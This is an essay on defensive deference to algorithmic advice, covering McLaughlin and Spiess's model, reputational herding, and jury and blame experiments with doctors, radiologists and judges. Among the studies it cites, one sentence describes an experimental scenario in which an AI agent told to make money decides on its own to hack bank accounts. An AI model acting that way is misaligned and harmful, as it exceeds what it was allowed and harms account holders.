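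The judge estimates, from everything he has seen and heard, that one defendant has an 8% risk of reoffending. The algorithm recommends detention. Among defendants who look like this one to the judge, it recommends detention twice as often for those who would reoffend as for those who would not. The judge should therefore double his odds that the defendant will reoffend, from 8:92 to 16:92, a probability of 14.8%. That is still below 20%, so he should release the defendant.

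An overtrusting judge treats the advice as if it were four times as likely for defendants who would reoffend as for those who would not. He therefore puts the odds of reoffending at 32:92, a probability of 25.8%, and detains the defendant. A defensive judge correctly estimates the risk at 14.8%, but he expects a penalty of 5 if he releases the defendant against the algorithm's advice and a crime follows. This lowers his threshold for detention to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%, so he detains the defendant too.

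| Judge | Estimated risk | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 14.8% | 20% | Release |
| Overtrusting | 25.8% | 20% | Detain |
| Defensive | 14.8% | 10% | Detain |

Of 27 such defendants, four would reoffend. Releasing all 27 leads to four crimes, for a total loss of 16, while detaining them all leads to 23 needless detentions, for a total loss of 23. Release is therefore better for society. For the defensive judge, though, each crime carries a loss of 9 instead of 4, so releasing everyone would give him a loss of 36, and he detains them. He would do the same with a much smaller penalty, since anything above 1.75 per crime makes release the worse choice for him.

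The two judges also make nearly the same mistakes with other defendants. When the algorithm recommends detention, an unbiased judge releases anyone whose risk he had put at 11.1% or less before seeing the advice. The overtrusting judge releases only those he had put at 5.9% or less, and the defensive judge only those at 5.3% or less. If the penalty were 4 instead of 5, the two would agree on every defendant whom the algorithm recommends detaining, because giving the advice twice the weight it deserves has the same effect in these cases as making a harmful release twice as bad for the judge.

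In this example, the defensive judge faces a penalty only if a crime follows. Some organisations penalise every override, even those that turn out well, for instance by requiring a written justification. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider this case. If the penalty for each override is 0.5, half the harm a needless detention does to society, the judge's threshold again falls to 10%. If the penalty is more than 1, he will detain a defendant he knows to be harmless, because overriding the algorithm would be worse for him. A modest amount of paperwork can therefore cause as much deference as a severe penalty that is rarely imposed.

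### What happens to the judge's own information

A judge often has information that the algorithm lacks. He may learn in court that a defendant has just started a job and moved in with his parents. This information has no effect on the outcome if the judge detains the defendant anyway. In the example, this happens whenever the algorithm recommends detention and the judge had put the risk between 5.3% and 11.1%.

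McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the penalties grow, people follow recommendations at least as often, and their decisions get worse or at best stay the same. As the penalties grow without limit, people override a recommendation only when they are certain it is wrong. In some settings, people make worse decisions with a recommendation than without one. The simplest example is an algorithm that gives advice at random. An unbiased judge would ignore it, but one who feared the penalty would still sometimes follow it. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest withholding some recommendations.

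The penalty matters most in difficult cases. A judge who is sure that a defendant is harmless doesn't fear a penalty for releasing him, because he expects no crime to follow. The less a judge knows, the more likely he is to make a mistake, and the more an extra penalty for some mistakes affects his choice. The model predicts that people with less experience, or less information about a case, will defer more. Automation bias experiments have also found that inexperienced people follow wrong advice more often, so this pattern alone fits either explanation.

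An extra penalty can also correct another mistake. Suppose a judge gives too little weight to crimes committed after release, treating each as only 1.5 times as bad as a needless detention. His threshold for detention is then 40%, twice what it should be. A penalty of 2.5 would lower it to the correct 20% whenever the algorithm recommends detention. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge this possibility, since their main results assume that the decision-maker weighs errors correctly apart from the penalty.

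### Sharing a mistake with others

Following advice can also protect a reputation if other people follow the same advice. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that an investment manager who worries about his reputation may copy another manager's decision and ignore good information of his own. This behavior, called reputational herding, harms investors but makes sense for the manager, because a shared mistake damages his reputation less than one he makes alone.

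An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose half of all managers are skilled, but nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which ones. A skilled manager's information about an investment is right 80% of the time, and an unskilled manager's is right 50% of the time. Two skilled managers who look at the same investment see the same evidence, so they are either both right or both wrong.

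Suppose two managers each follow their own information and the second is wrong. If the first made the same mistake, an employer should put the chance that the second is skilled at 46%, slightly below the original 50%, because both may be skilled and have happened to get misleading evidence. If the first was right, the chance drops to 13%. They cannot both be skilled, since they would then have agreed, and if only one is skilled, it is probably the one who was right.

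This gives the second manager a reason to copy the first. Suppose that good and bad investments are equally common and that his information contradicts the first manager's choice. The two managers are then equally likely to be right. If the second manager follows his own information, employers will put the chance that he is skilled at 53% if he turns out to be right and 13% if wrong, an average of 33%. If he copies the first manager, and employers expect him to, they learn nothing about him and the figure stays at 50%. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) says that conformity "preserves the fog" around a manager's ability, and adds that the first manager benefits too, because the imitation gives her cover.

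People also copy each other because other people's choices can be evidence of what is right. If two colleagues have each studied an investment and decided to buy, a third person may sensibly follow them even if her own information points the other way. Bikhchandani and Sharma distinguish these information cascades from reputational herding. In a cascade, people copy a choice because they believe it is probably right, whereas a manager protecting his reputation may copy a choice he thinks is wrong.

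Scharfstein and Stein thought that reputational herding required skilled managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding usually does not require shared mistakes, although they make it stronger. Being right makes a manager look skilled, so he has a reason to choose whatever is most likely to be right, even if one possible error is much worse than the other. A radiologist could have the same reason if her hospital judged her only by how often her readings were correct. With a 17% chance of cancer, she would be right 83% of the time if she agreed that the nodule was benign. She should still order the scan because a missed cancer does so much harm, even though agreeing would make her record look better.

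### When many people follow the same AI

Professionals who follow the same AI system share its mistakes. If a hospital learns that hundreds of good radiologists missed the same kind of tumour, it has little reason to think worse of any one of them. A radiologist who wrongly rejects the system's advice makes a mistake that the others did not, which gives the hospital more reason to doubt that radiologist's ability. Wide use of the same system could therefore strengthen reputational herding, because professionals can all copy its answer without first seeing what their peers decided.

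Skilled professionals who follow a widely used AI cannot show that they are better than it, yet they may override it only when they are very sure of themselves. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) analyses a similar choice, in which advisers recommend either a safe option, which produces no evidence about their ability, or a risky one that could prove them right or wrong. Concern for reputation leads advisers who are only just confident enough to justify the risk to play safe, although the most confident still take it. Professionals may behave the same way if following the AI is the safe option.

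Others could also come to judge professionals by whether they follow the AI. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor whose procedure harms a patient may escape a malpractice lawsuit only by showing that other doctors would accept what she did as normal practice. If most doctors follow an AI system, following it may become the norm. Overriding it would then be harder to defend in court, so even fewer doctors would do it. This could happen even if many doctors doubted the system, since their colleagues would see only that they followed it.

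There is some evidence that norms affect how people feel about using AI. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that people felt more regret when they went against the norm, and that it made no significant difference whether colleagues or superiors had set a norm in favour of AI. However, using AI still caused more regret than relying on human advice. AI may therefore protect people from regret less than a human expert would, at least until following AI becomes more normal.

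### Deference without fear of blame

Loss aversion, the other source of recommendation dependence that McLaughlin and Spiess consider, leads to the same formula. Suppose that a judge treats the recommended action as his reference point and feels any loss compared with it λ times as strongly as an equal gain. The extra cost of a harmful release against the algorithm's advice is then

*D* = (λ − 1)*c*<sub>II</sub>.

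The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated λ at about 2.25. With *c*<sub>II</sub> equal to 4, that gives *D* = 1.25 × 4 = 5, the same penalty as in the example. A loss-averse judge would therefore detain the same defendants as the defensive judge, but out of fear of regretting his decision rather than fear of what other people will do to him.

Hiding the judge's decisions from the public, or protecting him from punishment, should remove his reason to defer if he is defensive but not if he is loss-averse. Loss aversion also makes the extra penalty proportional to the ordinary loss from the error, so in the example the penalty for needless caution would be a quarter of the penalty for a harmful release. Institutions, by contrast, can set the two penalties in any proportion. Unless a study varies something like publicity or the threat of punishment, evidence that people defer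 too much to a recommendation they doubt shows recommendation dependence but not that blame is the cause.

### When people avoid AI to protect their reputation

Worry about what others think can also make people follow AI less. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork to categorise images. They answered each question, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would review their results and help decide who got more work at double the pay. The specialist saw only how accurate some workers were, but for others also saw how often they had changed their answer to match the AI's.

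Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on it was private and in 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They relied on the AI less when observed even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge them by their likely accuracy on the same task with the same kind of help. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good record on the platform did not remove the effect.

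The workers mainly feared that relying on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment. That fear may have been justified. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised a colleague slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer, although their pay depended only on their partner's accuracy. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people used AI advice less when others could see them using it, even though the observers' opinions could not affect their pay and using less advice lowered their chances of a performance bonus. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) suggests that relying on AI openly can also make a professional look less able or easier to replace.

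These results are consistent with Surden's argument because Almog's workers and Surden's judge fear different things. The specialist saw how often each worker had relied on the AI across the whole job, and no single error could hurt anyone. The judge fears one terrible outcome that critics can trace to one override. Following the AI is probably safer for people who expect others to examine individual failures, and riskier for people who expect others to judge their general competence. A radiologist may face both pressures, and could protect herself by following the system when a mistake might lead to a lawsuit and overriding it in minor cases to show that she thinks for herself.

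## Are people blamed less when they follow AI?

People who defer defensively follow advice they doubt because they expect others to blame them less if things go wrong than if they had overridden it. This strategy is sound only if they are right about that. Researchers have tested this by describing a decision that ended badly, varying what the AI had recommended, and asking people how much they blame the decision-maker.

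The answer depends on whom the follower is compared with. Advice protects followers from blame if people blame them less than someone who decided alone. It also adds a penalty for overriding, like *D* in McLaughlin and Spiess's formula, if people blame overriders more than someone who decided alone. A professional who has already received a recommendation can no longer decide alone, so the relevant comparison for her is between following and overriding. Followers can be blamed less than overriders even when the advice doesn't protect them, as long as overriding adds a penalty.

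### Doctors who accept or reject treatment advice

Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI, because the law favours standard care and an AI may recommend something else. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or a dose five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

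In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians at German university hospitals. They included physicians because German courts have no malpractice juries and usually rely on a medical expert whom the court appoints. The average ratings were:

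| Group | Accepts standard dose | Rejects standard dose | Accepts higher dose | Rejects higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. A doctor who doubts such advice therefore risks less blame by following it. When the AI recommended the higher dose, the doctor's decision to accept or reject the advice affected the ratings much less. The Americans in 2020 slightly preferred a doctor who accepted it, and the three later groups showed no significant preference.

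In the 2020 ratings, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not. For the higher dose, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87. The AI's support therefore raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose instead of the higher one raised it by 0.68. A doctor who accepts advice to give the standard dose gets both increases, and one who rejects it gets neither, so their ratings differ by 1.9 points. When the AI recommends the higher dose, the doctor can get only one of the increases, and accepting the advice scores just 0.54 points more than rejecting it.

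Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the four ratings come in the same order. But the AI's support helped the doctor by only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third as much as three years earlier. The two studies recruited people through different companies and worded the question slightly differently, so public attitudes may not have changed, but a doctor can't count on the larger figure.

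Both studies show that following standard advice is safer for the doctor than overriding it. Because neither included a doctor who worked without AI, they can't show whether the AI reduces blame for doctors who follow it or increases blame for those who override it. In both studies, the patient had also already been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is very sure the advice is wrong would make harm more likely by following it, which could outweigh the better rating that doctors get for following advice. In that case, even a purely self-interested doctor would override the AI.

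### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues included a radiologist who worked without AI. They asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. Each participant read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Those who said no sided with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how many did so in each version:

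| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it; 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Without information on error rates, the AI gave the radiologist little or no protection. The share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from 56.3% to 50% when the AI also missed the bleed, which could easily be chance, and it hardly fell in the cancer case. But overriding a correct AI raised that share by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Agreeing with the AI was therefore much safer than disagreeing with it, almost entirely because disagreeing led more jurors to side with the patient.

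A lawyer would consider this penalty large, but it may have only a modest effect on a radiologist's decisions. Suppose that, working alone, she would order a further test whenever the chance of a bleed exceeded 5%, which makes missing a bleed 19 times as bad for her as ordering a needless test. Suppose also that she minds missing a bleed only because she might lose in court. If the AI's alarm raises that risk from 56.3% to 72.9%, missing a bleed becomes about 25 times as bad as a needless test, and her threshold falls to about 4%. Apart from the information it gives her about the scan, the alarm would change her decision only when she puts the chance of a bleed between 4% and 5%. The effect would be larger if ignoring an alarm also made patients more likely to sue. The experiment could not measure this because every version began with a lawsuit.

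### What error rates do to the verdict

Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist in every version, though less in the cancer case. According to Bernstein, this is because people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

That explanation fits the false alarms better than the all-clears. Hearing that a system's all-clears are wrong only 1% of the time would hardly make anyone think less of it. Jurors may instead have reasoned that if such a reliable system missed the bleed, a careful radiologist could have missed it too.

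Hearing the false alarm rate may have made jurors too lenient toward the radiologist. Fewer than half of the jurors who heard it sided with the patient, about the same share as when no AI was involved. If half of the system's alarms are false, each alarm still means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again or order another test. A radiologist would need good evidence from the scan to dismiss such an alarm.

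Giving jurors an error rate also did not remove the incentive to defer. In the brain bleed case, error rates brought the radiologist who overrode the AI back to about the level of one who worked alone. But they also helped the radiologist who followed the AI, so following remained safer, at 34% against 48.8%. In the cancer case, the gap between following and overriding was slightly wider with error rates (16.7 points) than without them (15.2). However, each group of jurors heard only one of the two rates, and a real jury might hear both.

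The cancer case resembles the worried radiologist's situation with the nodule, since her system's all-clears are also wrong 1% of the time. If she follows it and the patient has cancer, telling a jury that rate might help her, but 56.4% of these jurors still sided with the patient. She would be wrong to think that naming the system in the file makes her safe in court. The experiment did not measure how her department would react to a needless scan, which is a separate problem.

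### Reading the scan twice

In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues asked whether jurors also care how the radiologist reached the wrong conclusion. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and that the radiologist had dismissed the finding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then again with it, and found no bleed either time.

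In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 74.7% of the jurors who read about a single reading sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those who read about two. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the one for a radiologist who uses no AI, although that comparison is between separate experiments.

The jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who missed the same bleed twice. They may have seen the second reading as extra care, or they may have valued that he formed his own opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show which mattered. It also doesn't show whether a second reading would help a radiologist who agrees with an AI that is wrong.

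Baird, a co-author of both studies, thinks the penalty for disagreement already gives radiologists a reason to defer to AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Patients then have to go through follow-up tests and the anxiety that comes with them.

### Judges who follow or override an algorithm

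Surden predicted that a judge who overrides a risk score will face more criticism than one who follows it. Ozer and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison and the driver then causes another drunk-driving accident that kills a pedestrian. The judge either decides alone or follows or goes against advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

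About 2,800 people in two representative US samples rated how much they blamed the judge. They blamed the judge more for following the algorithm (by 9% of the scale) or overriding it (by 6%) than for deciding alone. The difference between following and overriding could easily be due to chance. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects. When the algorithm had recommended probation, people also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less.

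In a further sample of 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but smaller and no longer statistically significant. The algorithm may therefore make no difference to how much people blame a judge. Either way, the average results showed neither the extra penalty for overriding the algorithm nor the protection for following it that Surden expected.

Ozer and colleagues suggest that following an algorithm can look like abdicating one's own judgment. In the further sample, people who read about the judge who followed the algorithm were more likely to think she should have relied more on her own judgment, and those who thought so blamed her more. One respondent wrote of judges that "they hold the office". The researchers estimate that this view explains about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but the extra blame was not significant in that sample. Some people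 may also have decided that the judge should have thought for herself only because they already blamed her.

Blame also varied with respondents' trust in experts, which the averages don't show. Among those who read about a judge overriding the algorithm, the people who trusted experts most blamed her about 33% more than the people who trusted them least. Surden may therefore be right about a public that trusts experts, but only a minority of this sample trusted them enough to blame the overriding judge more than one who had decided alone.

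### When punishment costs money

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let people spend their own money to punish someone, whereas blaming someone in a survey is free. A first group chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some of them first read advice, written by GPT-4 or by a person, that urged either the selfish or the generous choice. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 points on punishing each choice, and every point they spent took three from the person who made that choice.

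Participants spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent less (4.34) if the person had followed selfish advice, and more (6.12) if the person had ignored generous advice. Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a person, although participants held someone who followed selfish advice more responsible when it came from an AI.

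People even punished generous choices slightly more when those choices went against selfish advice. Some evaluators may simply have disliked people ignoring advice. But a selfish choice differs from a medical mistake because the person knew exactly what the selfish option would do, so the advice worked as an excuse or a temptation. A doctor receives advice about a fact she is unsure of, and people may judge her by whether she had good reason to believe the advice.

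### Handing a task to a machine

People may avoid more blame if they hand over the whole decision. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 participants at a German university solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. For one group, the delegate was another participant. For the other, it was an algorithm that made as many errors as the participants did. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or lower the pay of the person who had made that choice by up to €4.

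In the algorithm group, people whose answer was wrong received an average reward of about €0.85 if they had relied on their own work and about €1.30 if they had delegated to the algorithm. Delegating to a person made no significant difference (€0.83 compared with €0.73). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment.

The evidence for this is weak. The result for the algorithm only just reached statistical significance, and the study doesn't report a direct test of whether delegating to a machine helped more than delegating to a person. The average participant rewarded people after every kind of failure, so "less punishment" here means a larger reward. Participants delegated to the algorithm about as often as to a person, so they didn't exploit the difference.

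Delegation also differs from following advice. A doctor or judge who takes advice still makes the final choice, and people seem to blame whoever makes that choice. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one agent told another to make money, and the second decided on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the second agent more, whether it was the human or the AI. Professionals with the final say may therefore be less protected from blame than people who let a machine decide.

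### Human-AI teams

When a human and an AI work as a team and nobody knows which of them caused an error, people tend to hold the human more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people. In each, a bank team made up of either two people or a person and an AI made an error with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants or approving loans that people could not afford. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100.

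Participants assigned the same human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the employee was paired with an AI. They did so even when they imagined being that employee and could have shifted responsibility to the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to perceived autonomy, the idea that an AI has to stay within limits that people set, while a human worker could have acted differently.

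An AI may therefore protect people from blame less than a human colleague would, which is the opposite of what Feier and colleagues found. But the studies measured blame differently. In the puzzle experiment, everyone knew that the delegate had made the error, and participants decided how much to pay the person who had delegated. In the loan experiments, nobody knew who was at fault, and participants had to assign to the human any responsibility they did not assign to the AI. Ozer and colleagues let people blame the judge and the algorithm separately, and blaming one did not reduce the blame for the other. None of the loan experiments varied whether the human had followed or overridden the AI, so they provide little evidence about whether deferring to the AI reduces blame.

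### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from who is judging. German physicians rated the chemotherapy decisions as more reasonable than members of the public did. They also rated a doctor who accepted the unusual dose as highly as one who accepted the standard dose, so the AI's support may have mattered more to them than whether the dose was standard. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often hold developers and institutions responsible. A doctor may therefore expect less blame from a medical expert than from a patient's family.

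Blame also depends on the kind of error. A missed bleed is still visible on the scan when the case comes to court. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once an abnormality is obvious enough for jurors to see, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. If the AI detected it too, the mistake may look even worse. A judge using a risk score has no such image to misread. The score predicts what a defendant might do, and most people know that such predictions can fail. They also expect judges to use their own judgment, whereas they may regard an AI that reads scans as a medical test.

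Hindsight probably adds to the blame for overriding in all of these medical cases. Every story ended in harm, so participants were comparing a doctor who had followed bad advice with one who had ignored good advice. Even if both decisions were equally sensible at the time, ignoring good advice looks worse once the outcome is known. The comparison still indicates how much blame to expect after a bad outcome, but it can't show whether people object to overrides as such, because nobody judged an override that turned out well.

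### What invented cases leave out

In a real malpractice trial, lawyers for each side can call experts, who may disagree about the AI's advice, and the jurors deliberate together. Stremitzer, a co-author of both chemotherapy studies, says in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that liability also depends on this testimony and on the dynamic among jurors. A person who reads a short scenario alone may react more strongly to the AI's recommendation than a jury that spends days on the details of the case.

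Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury. Jurors' opinions still matter in those cases, since lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. But the experiments can't show how much rejecting an AI recommendation would add to a settlement, or how often it would lead a lawyer to take the case.

Employers and regulators may judge people quite differently. A hospital, for instance, can question an override without waiting for a lawsuit. A company also has reasons to say that its staff made the decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, whose algorithm allegedly led to the denial of care that patients needed. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. This defence may protect the company, but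 it directs attention to the reviewers. Killoran and Park add that courts consider which people made which decisions and what duties they had, not whether an AI is responsible.

The studies of doctors, radiologists and judges also provide little evidence about blame for needless caution. Bernstein and colleagues did not include a case where a radiologist ordered an unnecessary scan, and Ozer and colleagues did not include one where a judge jailed someone needlessly. The experiments therefore can't confirm McLaughlin and Spiess's expectation that needless caution brings the smaller penalty.

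None of the experiments compared people who believed the AI's advice with people who followed it despite doubts. This is a serious gap, because a person who defers defensively has doubts by definition. Jurors who forgive a radiologist for an honest mistake might be much harsher if her notes showed that she suspected cancer and discharged the patient anyway. Following the AI may therefore protect her only if she doesn't record her doubts.

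### Mistaken expectations about blame

Surden's judge has a reason to defer if she expects blame, even if she is mistaken, so Ozer and colleagues' results do not rule out defensive deference in court. They do suggest that judges who defer for fear of public blame may be protecting themselves against a risk that is small or doesn't exist.

Professionals disagree about what to expect. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about AI in psychiatry, doctors worried about their legal position if they disagreed with an AI's recommendation. But one psychiatrist thought that having relied on the AI would be no defence if a patient died by suicide: "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." A psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* also expected to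 be liable, as the clinician of record, for harm that resulted from following an AI.

The law partly supports these two psychiatrists. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts think the professional remains responsible for the final decision when an AI only assists, and a doctor who negligently follows flawed advice can face a malpractice suit. Someone who shares that view has less reason to defer than someone who thinks the AI will protect her from blame, even if both work in the same hospital under the same rules. Experience may do little to correct either belief, since few malpractice cases end in a public verdict and those that do can take years.

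## What evidence could tell the two explanations apart?

The overtrusting judge and the defensive judge make the same decision, to detain. That decision shows only that the judge's estimate of the risk was above his threshold for detention, not whether the advice had pushed the estimate too high or fear of blame had pushed the threshold too low. To find out, researchers have to measure the estimate separately, or change either the estimate or the threshold while keeping the other fixed.

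The usual measures of reliance can't tell the two explanations apart. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers count how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer, or calculate the weight people give its advice. Agreement is the crudest measure, because people also agree with an AI when they would have reached the same answer alone. Switching and weight show that the advice changed the answer, but someone who defers defensively also changes their answer. The paper describes overreliance as typically unintentional and as a result of misplaced trust, which leaves out defensive deference.

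Asking people how much they trust the system does not tell the two explanations apart, because people sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out. That review covers 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used novices. Novices have no professional reputation to protect, so those 20 studies had little chance of finding defensive deference.

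Six tests could do better. The table shows what to expect from a person who has been following wrong advice.

| Test | If she trusts the AI too much | If she defers defensively |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for private, rewarded estimates before and after the advice | Her estimate moves too far towards the advice | Her estimate moves about the right amount, but her decision does not fit it |
| Make the decision anonymous | No change | She follows the advice less |
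| Reduce the penalty for overriding and keep the information the same | No change | She follows the advice less |
| Correct her beliefs about the AI's accuracy and keep the penalty the same | She follows the advice less | Little change |
| Record whether she looked at the contrary evidence | She often did not look | She usually looked |
| Compare errors that others can see with errors that stay hidden | She defers about equally in both cases | She defers mainly where others could see an error |

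### Private estimates

Suppose researchers ask both judges for the defendant's risk before and after the recommendation, and promise to keep the answers secret. Both judges say 8% beforehand. Afterwards the overtrusting judge says 25.8% and the defensive judge says 14.8%, although both detain the defendant. The researchers can tell from the second judge's answer that he is being defensive only if they know that his normal threshold is 20%, which they can work out from his decisions in cases without a recommendation. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) similarly concludes that measuring the beliefs of people who learn by watching others helps to separate different kinds of error, but that researchers also need other variation in the data.

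The overtrusting judge's 25.8% is too high only if the advice deserved less weight than he gave it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose judging this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first judgment and the AI's recommendation, and chooses between the two judgments as well as anyone could.

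Researchers can pay people for accurate estimates to encourage careful answers. In one common method, a judge states a probability *q* that the defendant will reoffend and receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the defendant reoffends and 1 − *q*² otherwise. A judge who believes the risk is *p* expects to earn the most by stating *p*.

This works only if the judge has no other stake in the outcome, a condition that researchers often overlook, according to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021). Suppose a new crime would get the judge into trouble, and that extra money would then be worth twice as much to him. His best answer becomes

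*q* = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

For the defensive judge, whose real estimate is 14.8%, this gives 25.8%, the same figure the overtrusting judge gives. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) argues that ordinary choices cannot reveal the beliefs of someone in this position unless researchers assume that the stake makes no difference.

Another problem is that a detained defendant cannot reoffend, so nobody can check the estimate. Researchers could avoid both problems by having judges assess old files on people whom other judges had released. The researchers would know whether those people reoffended, and the judges would have nothing to fear from the outcome. But a judge reading a file might weigh the advice differently than he would when questioning someone in court.

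Asking people for an estimate before they see the advice can also reduce automation bias, since people tend to defer less once they have formed their own view. Most of the 22 studies in the review asked for a first answer, so they may have understated how much people defer in ordinary work. Researchers can check for this by asking only half of the participants for a first estimate.

### Anonymous and public decisions

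A person who defers to AI to avoid criticism should defer less when nobody can find out who made the decision. But being watched can also reduce deference. Freelancers in Almog's study relied on AI less when an evaluator could see their reliance, because they did not want to seem unsure of themselves. If professionals have this worry and also fear blame for overriding the AI, the two effects could cancel out, and a comparison of public and anonymous decisions would show no difference.

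Being watched can also make people more attentive. The freelancers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds (10%) longer on their first answers, though those answers were no more accurate. In other jobs the extra care might prevent errors, and overreliance caused by automation bias would then seem to respond to accountability.

Anonymity removes embarrassment as well as the threat of punishment. Embarrassment was enough to change people's behaviour in the companion experiment by Almog (2025), where observers had no influence over pay. But anonymity does not remove the regret that people in *Would I regret being different?* expected to feel after going against a norm, so someone who still defers anonymously may be avoiding regret without trusting the AI at all.

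A better design would hold all participants accountable for bad outcomes and vary only whether the reviewer can see what the AI recommended. Participants in both conditions would then have much the same reason to be careful and would get the same information from the recommendation. But the recommendation could protect someone who followed it, or be held against someone who overrode it, only if the reviewer could see it. If people follow the advice more when the reviewer can see it, they are probably deferring defensively.

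### Changing the penalty

A hospital could promise radiologists that, for a random half of their cases, nobody will question a decision to override the AI. The scans and the AI would stay the same, so if radiologists wrongly followed the AI less often in those cases, that would point to fear of blame.

Real events rarely change only the penalty. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that bail judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants more often just before a contested election, when the public watches judges more closely. But an election may also make any crime by a released defendant worse for the judge, whatever the algorithm recommended. If the cost of such a crime rises from 4 to 9 in the earlier example, the judge's threshold for detention falls from 20% to 10% for every defendant. He will then agree with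 more recommendations to detain because he is detaining more people overall. To rule this out, researchers would need to check whether he also became harsher in cases without a recommendation.

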